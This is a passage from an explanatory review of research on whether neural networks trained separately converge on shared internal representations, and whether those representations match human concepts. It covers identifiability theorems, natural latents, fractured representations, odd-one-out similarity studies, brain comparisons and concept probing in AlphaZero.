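The third reason is simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones, and Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. But what counts as simple may depend on the network's design, so very different learners could settle on different simple solutions.

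In a comparison of 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar internal representations. All three pressures would produce this pattern, because more capable models are usually larger and trained on more data.

The pressures might make models converge without making them converge on a description of the world. For that step, Huh and colleagues analyse an idealised learner. It receives pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. In the best solution, the dot product of two activations equals, up to a constant,

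log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))],

where *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of observing *x* and *y* close together. If thunder follows lightning ten times as often as chance would predict, their value is log 10, or about 2.3. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and that no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for captions, so the dot products are too. Since dot products determine lengths and angles, the two centred representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

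Real captions don't satisfy the assumption, because one caption can fit many pictures. In a partial test on real data, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and this arrangement roughly matched the one in language models.

### When matching answers force a linear match

Identifiability theorems offer a more rigorous way to explain agreement. They describe how much a representation can vary once a model has learned its task perfectly. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves one that covers many classifiers and language models.

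These models take the dot product of their last activation *a*(*x*) with an output vector *u*(*y*) for each label *y*, and turn the results into probabilities:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*u*(*y*) · *a*(*x*)) / Σ exp(*u*(*y*′) · *a*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all labels *y*′. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens. Let a second model have last activations *b*(*x*) and output vectors *v*(*y*), and let both models' activations have *d* numbers. The theorem makes two assumptions:

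- The models give every label the same probability for every input.
- There are *d* + 1 labels, *y*₀ to *y*_d, for which the *d* differences *u*(*y*ᵢ) − *u*(*y*₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The same is true of the differences *v*(*y*ᵢ) − *v*(*y*₀).

Then there is an invertible matrix *M* such that *b*(*x*) = *Ma*(*x*) for every input *x*.

The proof starts by dividing the probability of *y*ᵢ by that of *y*₀, which cancels the sum. Taking the logarithm leaves (*u*(*y*ᵢ) − *u*(*y*₀)) · *a*(*x*). The same calculation for the second model gives the same number, because its probabilities are the same. If the rows of *U* are the differences *u*(*y*ᵢ) − *u*(*y*₀), and the rows of *V* are the second model's corresponding differences, then *Ua*(*x*) = *Vb*(*x*), so *M* = *V*⁻¹*U*.

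The theorem cannot guarantee a rotation, because stretching the activations doesn't always change the answers. If the activation is (3, 1) and the output vector is (2, 5), the score is 11. Doubling the first number in every activation and halving it in every output vector gives (6, 1) and (1, 5), and the score is still 11.

The theorem's assumptions exclude most of the experiments in the earlier sections. It applies only to the last activation, while most stitches join earlier layers. Both models must have the same labels, so it doesn't cover stitching an image classifier to a language model. There must also be more labels than dimensions in the last activation. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement because its labels are about 50,000 tokens, but a classifier with ten categories and 512 dimensions does not.

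### Almost the same answers

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so it matters whether the theorem still holds approximately. Researchers usually measure the difference between two models' probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching one model's activations to the other's.

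To show this, they built pairs of models whose activations formed one cluster per label, with the clusters arranged in a different order in each model. They then made the output vectors longer, so that both models became more certain of the same answers. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations exactly, never rose above 0.001.

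This can happen because a confident model gives nearly all the probability to one label. If a picture is clearly a cat, changing the probability of "chair" from one in a million to one in a billion barely affects the divergence. But those tiny probabilities help determine where the cat cluster lies in relation to the others.

Something similar happened when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only two numbers in the last layer. One network put trucks between cars and ships, while another put them between cars and horses. The two performed about equally well, but their canonical correlation was only 0.55. This example is less extreme, since the networks' probabilities also differed a lot, and two dimensions leave little room to put every category next to all the categories it resembles. On a simple artificial task, wider networks had more similar representations, as we would expect from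 the capacity pressure.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that two models' representations approximately match under a linear map if the models' scores are close before they are turned into probabilities. This is stricter than requiring the probabilities to be close, and ordinary training doesn't directly reward it. When the researchers trained image networks to copy another network's probabilities, the copies lost much of the information about visual attributes that a linear probe could read from the original. Networks trained to copy the scores preserved more of that information.

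*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every training run gives a model the same outputs, its middle-layer activations will also be nearly the same, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The remaining difference depends on how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances, and it is zero if they preserve distances locally. That condition is hard to check in a real network, although some common training techniques push networks towards it.

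Nelson and colleagues also distinguish statistical from structural identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the model produces the same one again. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data, such as the position of an object in a picture. Two models can therefore learn the same representation even if it doesn't match those factors. Proving that it does match them takes further assumptions about how the world produces the data.

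### When training fixes everything but a rotation

Some training objectives leave a system less freedom in how it represents its inputs. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, trains on pairs of related inputs, such as two captions of one scene. It learns to give both inputs in a pair similar activations while keeping activations spread out overall, so that they don't all collapse to one point.

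*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* includes a proof that separately trained JEPAs agree up to a rotation or reflection, even if one learns from images and the other from text. In the simplest version, every input determines the state of the world, and any two states are paired as often in the image data as in the text data. Both models then solve the same mathematical problem in different coordinates. If that problem has only one answer up to rotation or reflection, both models must find it.

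*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) argues that this last condition usually fails if both members of a pair always show the same state. Suppose the world consists of a dog, a cat and a jellyfish, equally common, and the model represents each with one number. The numbers must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Encoding | Dog | Cat | Jellyfish |
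|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Second | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

If every pair shows the same animal twice, both encodings are perfect, because each animal always gets the same number. But flipping the sign, the only "rotation" possible in one dimension, doesn't turn one encoding into the other. If some pairs show a dog and a cat, perhaps because both live in the same house, the first encoding is penalised for putting them far apart. The second encoding and its sign-flipped version are then the only best answers.

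In this account, models agree because their training pairs show the same relations between things. Two models that both learn about dogs and cats could still differ if their data related the animals in different ways. Li also points out that the theorem doesn't apply to the paper's own experiments, since a caption describes only part of a picture. The JEPA paper acknowledges this limit.

A JEPA trained on about 22 million pairs of texts describing the same scene agreed with DINOv2 about as well as a next-token predictor trained on 900 million samples from the same collection. The paper's explanation is that a next-token predictor effectively pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation. Those two parts share the writer's word choice as well as the subject, and no image model could learn word choice from pictures.

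No such theorem guarantees a rotation between ordinary language models, yet rotations did nearly as well as unrestricted linear maps in Murphy and Brostow's steering tests. Rescaling activations to a standard length doesn't seem to be the cause, because replacing that step in a small image transformer didn't make rotations any less effective relative to linear maps. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the models have learned the same relations among concepts, but have not yet tested this.

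### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one system's concepts must be translatable into another's, however the two were built. Their answer is a mathematical version of part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. A latent is a quantity that a system uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of what the system observes, such as the exact states of two distant regions of the gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

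- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. Formally, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ)*P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ. Formally, Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

When a gas has settled to an even temperature, that temperature approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once you know the temperature, knowing the positions of the molecules in one region barely helps you predict the positions of those in the other.

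Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to *X*₁ and *X*₂ but explain them with different latents, *A* and *B*. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition, then *A* is a function of *B*, so anyone who knew the value of *B* could work out the value of *A*.

To see why, fix *B* at some value. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are now independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. But *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are always equal, in Alice's model by redundancy and in Bob's because he assigns the same probabilities to the observations. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they never vary. So once *B* is fixed, *A* has only one possible value.

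Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee this. Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once *X*₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁ alone. Bob could also use *X*₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of *X*₂ alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

### A biased coin in two batches

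Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Suppose Bob thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias, while Alice thinks only about which side came up more often in the first batch.

Bob's latent meets the mediation condition exactly, because once the bias is known, the first batch says nothing more about the second. Alice's latent is only approximately redundant, since the second batch might have a different majority. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. (A fair coin flip has 1 bit.)

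A rough calculation explains the number. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The majority is therefore in serious doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which is true of about 6% of coins. For those coins the uncertainty is close to 1 bit, so the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits.

In the approximate version of the theorem for two observations, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so Bob can nearly always translate his concept into Alice's. But almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, so a translation that is good on average may still be useless for borderline cases.

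Alice can't translate in the other direction, because a bias of 0.6 and a bias of 0.9 would both probably produce a majority of heads. Her latent also fails the mediation condition. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second will probably have about as many, which one couldn't predict from the majority alone. The bias is close to a natural latent, since either batch gives about the same estimate of it.

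### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the two parts, though they may disagree about everything else. If an AI predicts those parts much better than people do, the theorem doesn't apply. Bob's latent must also explain everything that connects the two parts. A natural latent may not exist.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that some function exists, not that translation follows a simple rule. The function could be far too complicated for a stitching layer to learn. Bob may also use *X*₁ itself as his latent, so he could be storing raw pixels, which hold the information without the concept.

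The theorem also doesn't show that training finds natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer reason to expect that it does. A natural latent contains no more than is needed to connect the two parts, so a system with limited capacity that must predict one part from the other will tend to use it. A system that must handle missing information also benefits from using it, because it can recover the latent from whichever part remains.

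### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that good performance doesn't imply a well-organised representation. Its main example is two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every position draws the whole picture. The researchers can draw any single neuron's response in the same way.

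The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked from sets of 15 and the software bred new ones from their choices. It draws a skull, though nobody had set out to make one. The researchers then gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it by ordinary gradient descent to copy the picture. Its skull is almost indistinguishable from the original.

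The networks are very different inside. The Picbreeder network produces symmetrical patterns in its early layers and has separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns that become symmetrical only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network produces meaningless distortions.

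Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces do the same job, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with each other. A model would have a fractured concept of counting if it counted apples and bricks by different mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 has this problem. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time.

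The disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues looked along other directions in the activations and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these checks because the trained network might contain the same features in a rotated form.

The skulls are some evidence against the simplicity pressure, because gradient descent didn't find a tidy solution that existed for the same network design. They are weaker evidence about the pressure from many tasks, because the trained network had only one picture to learn. They don't contradict the linear identifiability theorem, which covers only the last activations in models of a particular form. Kumar and colleagues also compared a trained network with an evolved one, not two trained networks, and trained networks might share the same kind of disorder.

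Huh and colleagues argue that each new task leaves fewer possible solutions. But *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up to the skull study, argues that well-organised representations are rare among the solutions to a given problem, so most current training methods will probably miss them. A fractured network could handle each new task by adding another separate piece. More tasks would then force models to share concepts only if the network ran out of room for new pieces, or if training favoured reusing old ones.

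### Shared designs and shared data

Much of the agreement between models may come from how people build them. Most large models have similar designs, and even untrained language models can have high CKA. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that run well on existing chips. Both habits would make models more alike than learning about the same world would on its own.

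Models might share concepts because they learn about the same world, or because they learn the same word associations from similar text. These two explanations are harder to separate. Murphy and Brostow tested the second by comparing lens vectors and removing from the comparison whatever simple word co-occurrence statistics could predict. Similarity between language models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, so those statistics explain little of it. The models could still have learned more complicated patterns from the same sources.

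### Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

Agreement between today's models fits every explanation, but the explanations differ on when it should increase and when it should break down.

| Explanation | Agreement should increase with | It should break down when |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks | More tasks at a fixed size | Each model has one narrow task |
| Capacity | Size, with data and tasks fixed | Models are too small |
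| Simplicity | More similar built-in preferences | Designs favour different solutions |
| Identifiability | Closer output scores | Models match only on their likeliest answers |
| Natural latents | More redundant evidence for a concept | Only one part of the input reveals the concept |
| Shared design or data | More similar designs and sources | Designs and sources differ |

Comparing published models can't separate the effects of size, data and tasks well, because larger models are usually also trained on more data and more tasks. Researchers would have to change one factor at a time. The JEPA experiments came close by keeping the texts fixed and changing how the model learned from them. The large gain in agreement suggests that the relations in the training data matter a great deal, and that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to produce agreement.

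The idea that models share concepts because of natural latents could be tested concept by concept. A researcher could hide different halves of a picture and measure how well each visible half reveals a property, such as the colour of a bicycle or the number on its licence plate. If the idea is right, models should agree more about the colour, which almost any patch of the frame reveals, than about the number. If they agreed equally about both kinds of property, after allowing for how common and useful each property was, natural latents would not be the reason models share concepts.

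To detect fractured concepts, researchers need to intervene in the models. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data but respond differently to interventions. For example, a researcher could find a steering vector that makes a model count one apple too many, then test it on bricks. If the model has a single concept of counting, the vector should work on both. The researcher could then translate the vector into a second model, using a translation fitted on other concepts. If the translated vector also worked on bricks, the two models would share a concept of counting. If it worked only on apples, they might share only a way of counting apples.

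*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a term to the training objective that is meant to produce better-organised representations. This would allow another test. If one well-organised set of concepts fits the world best, networks trained with such a term should have more similar concepts than ordinary networks do, even when their designs and data differ.

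## Does agreement between models extend to people?

Nobody can stitch a network to a person. If the person were the receiver, a researcher would have to set particular neurons to chosen values and let the rest of the brain respond. If the person were the sender, the researcher would have to record those neurons one by one. The brain scans that researchers usually compare with networks measure blood flow in blocks of tissue almost two millimetres wide, not the activity of individual neurons.

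Researchers use three substitutes. Each can support only some of the four claims about shared concepts: that two systems have the same information, arrange it in the same shape, use it in the same way, or share a concept that a person can grasp.

| Substitute | What researchers compare | What a match can support |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgments | Which things people and models group together | Same shape, and same use if the study also finds the reasons for each choice |
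| Brain recordings | Activations and brain responses to the same inputs | Same information, and same shape if the study compares distances |
| Labels and words | A model's categories or features and the names people give them | Same use of a category, and grasp if the name lets people predict new cases |

### The odd one out

Researchers often collect similarity judgments by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. The third object affects how people compare the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food, but not if it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common.

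From many such choices, a program can work out a list of properties, or dimensions, that would explain them. Each object gets a weight of zero or more on each dimension, and the similarity *s* of two objects is the dot product of their weights. The probability that someone pairs objects *i* and *j* and rejects *k* is then

exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)).

Suppose the dimensions are food, drink and furniture. The tomato is at (2, 0, 0), milk and wine are both at (1, 2, 0), and the table is at (0, 0, 2). The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to the table, so people should pair the tomato with the milk about 79% of the time. If wine replaces the table, people should pair milk with wine about 91% of the time, because their similarity is 5. After the program has run, people name the dimensions by looking at the objects with the highest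 weights.

Most of this research uses one collection of 1,854 everyday objects, for which about 12,000 people recruited online made 4.7 million judgments. People often disagree, so even the best possible predictor would match only about 67% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put the same 4.7 million questions to two models, both since replaced. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The team kept 66 dimensions for each model and compared them with 66 human ones. GPT-3.5 had 31 dimensions that correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, and Gemini had 42. That is a fairly low bar, since at 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other.

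People, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all had dimensions for animals, food and transport. People also had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, which neither model had. GPT-3.5 may have lacked these because the descriptions it was given defined each kind of object but left out what the particular picture looked like. The models had separate dimensions for things like vegetables and frozen treats, which people seemed to treat just as food. People also took more into account when making their choices. Explaining nearly all of those choices took 7 to 13 dimensions per object, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

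These results are based on the models' answers, not their activations. A model trained on human writing could learn what people would say about tomatoes and milk without its activations reflecting the same similarities. Du and colleagues checked this with two models whose activations they could read. Qwen2-VL's similarities had a correlation of 0.70 with people's when calculated from its answers, but 0.42 when calculated from its activations. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The Qwen2-VL activations came from the part that processes images, so its later layers might match people better. Even so, a model's answers are weak evidence of how its representations are arranged.

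### The same choice for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by working from activations. They studied VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, and simulated its answers to the odd-one-out task. For any three pictures, they took the two whose late-layer activations had the largest dot product as the most similar pair and the third as the odd one out. From 20 million such choices they derived 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. Across all pairs of objects, the network's similarities correlated with people's at 0.55.

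At first, the network's dimensions looked much like human concepts. Twelve people labelled them with words such as "round", "green" and "food-related". When the researchers changed the colour, shape or background of a picture, the dimensions' values mostly rose and fell as expected from the labels.

The human and network lists had matching dimensions for animals. But some pictures of animals scored high on the human dimension and very low on the network's, while cages and mesh scored high on the network's. Someone relying on the label "animal" would wrongly predict a low network score for a picture of an empty cage. Being able to name a feature plausibly therefore doesn't by itself show that people understand it.

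Human dimensions were mostly about what things are, whereas many of the network's were about how things look. Other networks had the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions. To see whether this bias affected choices, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizable share of cases, the network and people picked the same odd one out but relied on different dimensions. Agreement on the answers therefore doesn't show that people and a network use the same concepts, just as it didn't for the colour and shape networks.

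### Where image models depart from people

Image models agree with each other mainly about broad categories. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that this is only partly true of the models' agreement with people. They collected three kinds of odd-one-out judgments. Some compared three things from very different categories, some compared three things within one category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. The table shows how often a range of image models gave the answer most people gave, and how reliably people agreed with each other.

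| Comparison | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models were good at finding the boundaries of a category but poor at relating one category to another. The weakest, a classifier, did little better than guessing at the broadest level. It placed lizards near plants and fruit, which can have similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Gröger and colleagues had found a similar gap between local and overall agreement when they compared image models with language models. Adding language didn't solve the problem, since two Gemini models that handle both text and images did only about as well as the better image models.

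Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to repair the mismatch in three steps:

1. Fit an affine map to one image model's activations so that they predict people's odd-one-out choices.
2. Use the adapted model to answer new odd-one-out questions about ImageNet pictures.
3. Train other image models to give similar answers, with similar degrees of confidence.

The first step is about as close as anyone has come to a stitching layer between a network and people. The adapted model predicted 61.7% of the choices in the test data, not far below the ceiling of about 67%. Much of the human arrangement must already have been in the activations, in a form a linear map could recover, even though the raw distances obscured it. The researchers fitted the map to give the right answers, as in task-loss matching, so its success alone is weak evidence of shared use. But the retrained models also improved on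 the new three-level test, which suggests the map had captured something general.

Retraining helped most with relations between distant categories, where the models agreed with the majority human answer more often than individual people did. Within categories, the best model scored 63% both before and after retraining. The retrained models also learned new categories better from a single labelled example in 32 of 40 comparisons. The human arrangement of concepts thus seems useful for more than imitating people, although people also chose the categories in those tests.

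### Robins, penguins and the word "bird"

Language models also match people better on which items belong to a category than on the category's internal structure. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items from 34 categories that psychologists had studied in the 1970s. They sorted each model's activations into clusters and compared these with the human categories, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. At their best layers, the models averaged about 0.55. Size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

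People also regard some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated categories best tended to match people's ratings less closely.

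The cosine is a crude test, though, because the activation for "bird" reflects everything the model has learned about the word. Typicality might lie along a direction that has little effect on the overall cosine. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that an affine map could recover a good deal of human similarity structure that was not apparent from raw distances in image models, and the same could be true here.

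Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They scored each set of categories by adding the information it keeps about individual items to the spread of activations within each category, where a lower total is better. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. But the comparison partly favors the clusters, because the clustering method minimizes that spread, and human categories were not designed to do so.

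A concept should also stay much the same from one task to another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested people and a language model, estimating the similarity between objects from feature lists, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. People's answers produced much the same similarities on all three tasks, but no two sets of the model's answers agreed as closely. If newer models have the same weakness, matching people on one task will be weak evidence that a model matches them on another.

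### Whether mistakes follow human categories

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) examines how a model relates its concepts to one another by testing whether a human hierarchy, in which oaks and maples are trees, accounts for the model's uncertainty. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 60% chance of being an oak, 20% a maple and 20% a willow. It has 1.37 bits of uncertainty about the species but none about whether the picture shows a tree. If it had split the same percentages among an elephant, a mushroom and a bus, moving up the hierarchy to animal, fungus and vehicle would have removed none of the uncertainty.

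They applied this to a small network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 broader groups. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, the group "people" accounted for 74% of the uncertainty. Over the whole test set, however, the network's confidence was concentrated in a single class or group in only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of the mistakes, it was spread across at least four unrelated concepts.

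Some of these mismatches come from the human hierarchy. It classes sharks as fish and dolphins as aquatic mammals, but sharks and dolphins look much alike in a picture 32 pixels wide. It also splits vehicles into two groups only because every group had to have exactly five members. The network may group things sensibly by appearance and still be marked wrong under the biological hierarchy. Its concepts would then differ from a zoologist's, but perhaps not from those of a person looking at the same tiny picture.

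### Do models and brains share the same dimensions?

The studies so far compare models with people but don't test whether agreement between models predicts agreement with people. Chen and Bonner (2025) tested this in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They took more than 200,000 directions from the activations of image networks that differed in starting weights, designs or training tasks. For each direction, they measured how well it could be predicted, first from other networks' activations and then from brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs.

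Most directions appeared in only one network and not in the brain scans. Directions that the networks shared also tended to appear in people's brains, with a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.68 between the two scores. Both scores tend to be higher for directions in which activations vary a lot, and when Chen and Bonner controlled for this, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Untrained networks also shared directions, but these matched the brain much less closely. In the late layers of trained networks, the shared directions grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports.

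Chen and Bonner provide the best direct evidence that agreement between models extends to people, but it covers only a small part of what the models represent. When they reduced each network to its ten most widely shared directions, its similarity to the brain barely changed. Ten directions can't capture many fine distinctions, so a network could score as very similar to the brain and still differ from people in most of its concepts.

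Similar doubts apply to language models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent studies, most of which fitted a linear map from a model's activations to brain scans. Several found that larger models predicted the brain better. But one study found that this advantage shrank or reversed when it controlled for the number of dimensions, and another found that models trained on just 100 million words were already close to the maximum. Brain recordings also can't show that a person grasps a concept, because people have no access to most of what their visual cortex computes.

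### Did the models get their concepts from us?

Models may agree with each other and with people because almost all of them learned from text, photographs or labels that people made, rather than because the world favours certain concepts. The retraining experiment shows that a shared human source can make models agree. The image models' representations were quite different from one another at first, but became much more alike after Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the models on human-like judgments. One language researcher whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed was similarly concerned that models trained on the same text could all pick up the same accidental associations, such as a tendency to confuse lawyers with painters.

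Learning from human data doesn't automatically produce human concepts. A classifier trained on human labels scored 36% on relations between distant categories. DINOv2, trained on pictures without labels or text, scored 57%, the highest of the models before retraining, so labels can't explain its advantage. In a preliminary comparison, Chen and Bonner also examined networks trained on separate collections of objects, complex scenes, faces and places. These networks still shared some directions, and the shared directions were again the most similar to the brain, so the quirks of any one collection don't explain the overlap.

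However, people took all those photographs and decided what was worth photographing. The same limitation affects a finding in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* that separately trained image and language models agree more about pictures people prefer. The study used pairs of computer-generated pictures, each pair made from one written prompt by a generator that had learned from human-made data. People may also have preferred the picture that fitted the prompt better, and a better fit would make the two models agree more.

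In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the explanations. They trained DINOv3 models from scratch, without labels, each on 10 million images of one kind: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. They then tested how well a linear map from each model's activations could predict brain responses to ordinary pictures. The models trained on everyday photographs were the most similar to the brain. But satellite and microscope images differ from everyday photographs in what they show as well as in who selected them. A model that has never seen a dog from the side may lack our concept of a dog no matter who took its pictures.

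A better experiment would use pictures of the same places and change only how the pictures are chosen. One model would learn from photographs that people took in a set of towns and forests. An identical model would learn from cameras that moved through the same places and took pictures at random times and in random directions, with no labels or captions. Both would then answer odd-one-out questions about things that appeared equally often in the two collections. If models match people because of the world itself, both models should match people about equally well, at least for concepts that are natural latents. If they match because people selected the pictures, the second model should match people less well.

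The researchers would have to score natural and manufactured things separately. A chair looks like a chair because someone designed it as one, so even randomly aimed photos of a furnished room reflect human concepts. Agreement about birds and rocks would be better evidence than agreement about chairs. Some game-playing systems learned without examples of human play, but people invented the games.

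### Concepts without a name

The tests also use human words to choose what they compare. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes the 1,854 objects in the odd-one-out studies as "concrete nameable nouns in the English language". The psychologists' categories and the CIFAR-100 classes also have names, as does every concept that Murphy and Brostow moved between image and language models. A model could have thousands of concepts that no language has a word for, and they might not affect its scores on these tests.

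Names determine which objects appear in the odd-one-out studies, but not which dimensions emerge from the choices. An unnamed concept could therefore show up as a dimension that nobody can interpret, but there were few such dimensions. Du and colleagues found 6 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 9 of Gemini's hard to interpret, compared with 4 of people's. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, raters could not classify about 9% of VGG-16's dimensions as visual or semantic, compared with 7% of the human ones. If these models relied on many unnamed concepts to compare everyday objects, the raters should have had difficulty more often.

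This reply works for everyday objects but not far beyond them. Questions about tomatoes and tables can't reveal a concept that a model uses only for computer code or protein sequences. The method Mahner and colleagues used also discards dimensions that matter for fewer than five objects, and it favours short, simple descriptions that people find easy to interpret. Chen and Bonner's directions could be found without anyone naming them, and most didn't appear in other networks or in the brain. Some of these may be leftovers from the random starting weights and others may be concepts that only one network has, but predicting one set of activations from another can't distinguish the two.

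To find out, researchers would have to start from the model's concepts instead of a list of nouns. They could pick features at random from a sparse autoencoder and keep those that change the model's output when used for steering, without first checking whether the features make sense to anyone. They would then show people some inputs that activate a feature strongly and some that don't, and ask them to sort new inputs the same way. Random directions and features with obvious names would serve as comparisons. If people did nearly as well on the nameless features as on the named ones, they would lack only words for those concepts. If they did no better than with random directions, tests based on named concepts would overstate how much of the model people can understand.

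## What happens when a model has a concept that people lack?

A concept that a model has and people lack may be unnamed, learnable or unlearnable.

People can apply an unnamed concept as soon as someone points it out. Many people, for example, were doomscrolling before they had a word for it. A learnable concept takes study, as quantum mechanics does. An unlearnable concept is too complex for anyone to grasp, even with good teaching. Which kind a concept is depends on the learner, since a grandmaster can learn chess ideas that a beginner can't yet follow.

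The sorting test proposed in the previous section can help tell these cases apart, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a similar one. People who succeed only after study have learned the concept. Failure is harder to interpret, because people might have succeeded with more time or a better teacher.

### Familiar concepts in a self-taught chess program

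Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because programs play far better than people and human players have spent centuries naming their ideas. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result. Before each move, AlphaZero uses the network in a search through possible lines of play.

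McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and used code to label them with familiar concepts, such as whether a player still had both bishops or how safe the king was. Some of the code came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. They then trained linear probes to read each concept from each layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

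The probes mostly did badly until about 32,000 training steps, then improved quickly. By the network's middle layers, they could read many of the concepts well. McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's forecasts from the number of each type of piece on each side. After 128,000 steps, the piece values implied by these predictions were close to those chess players commonly use.

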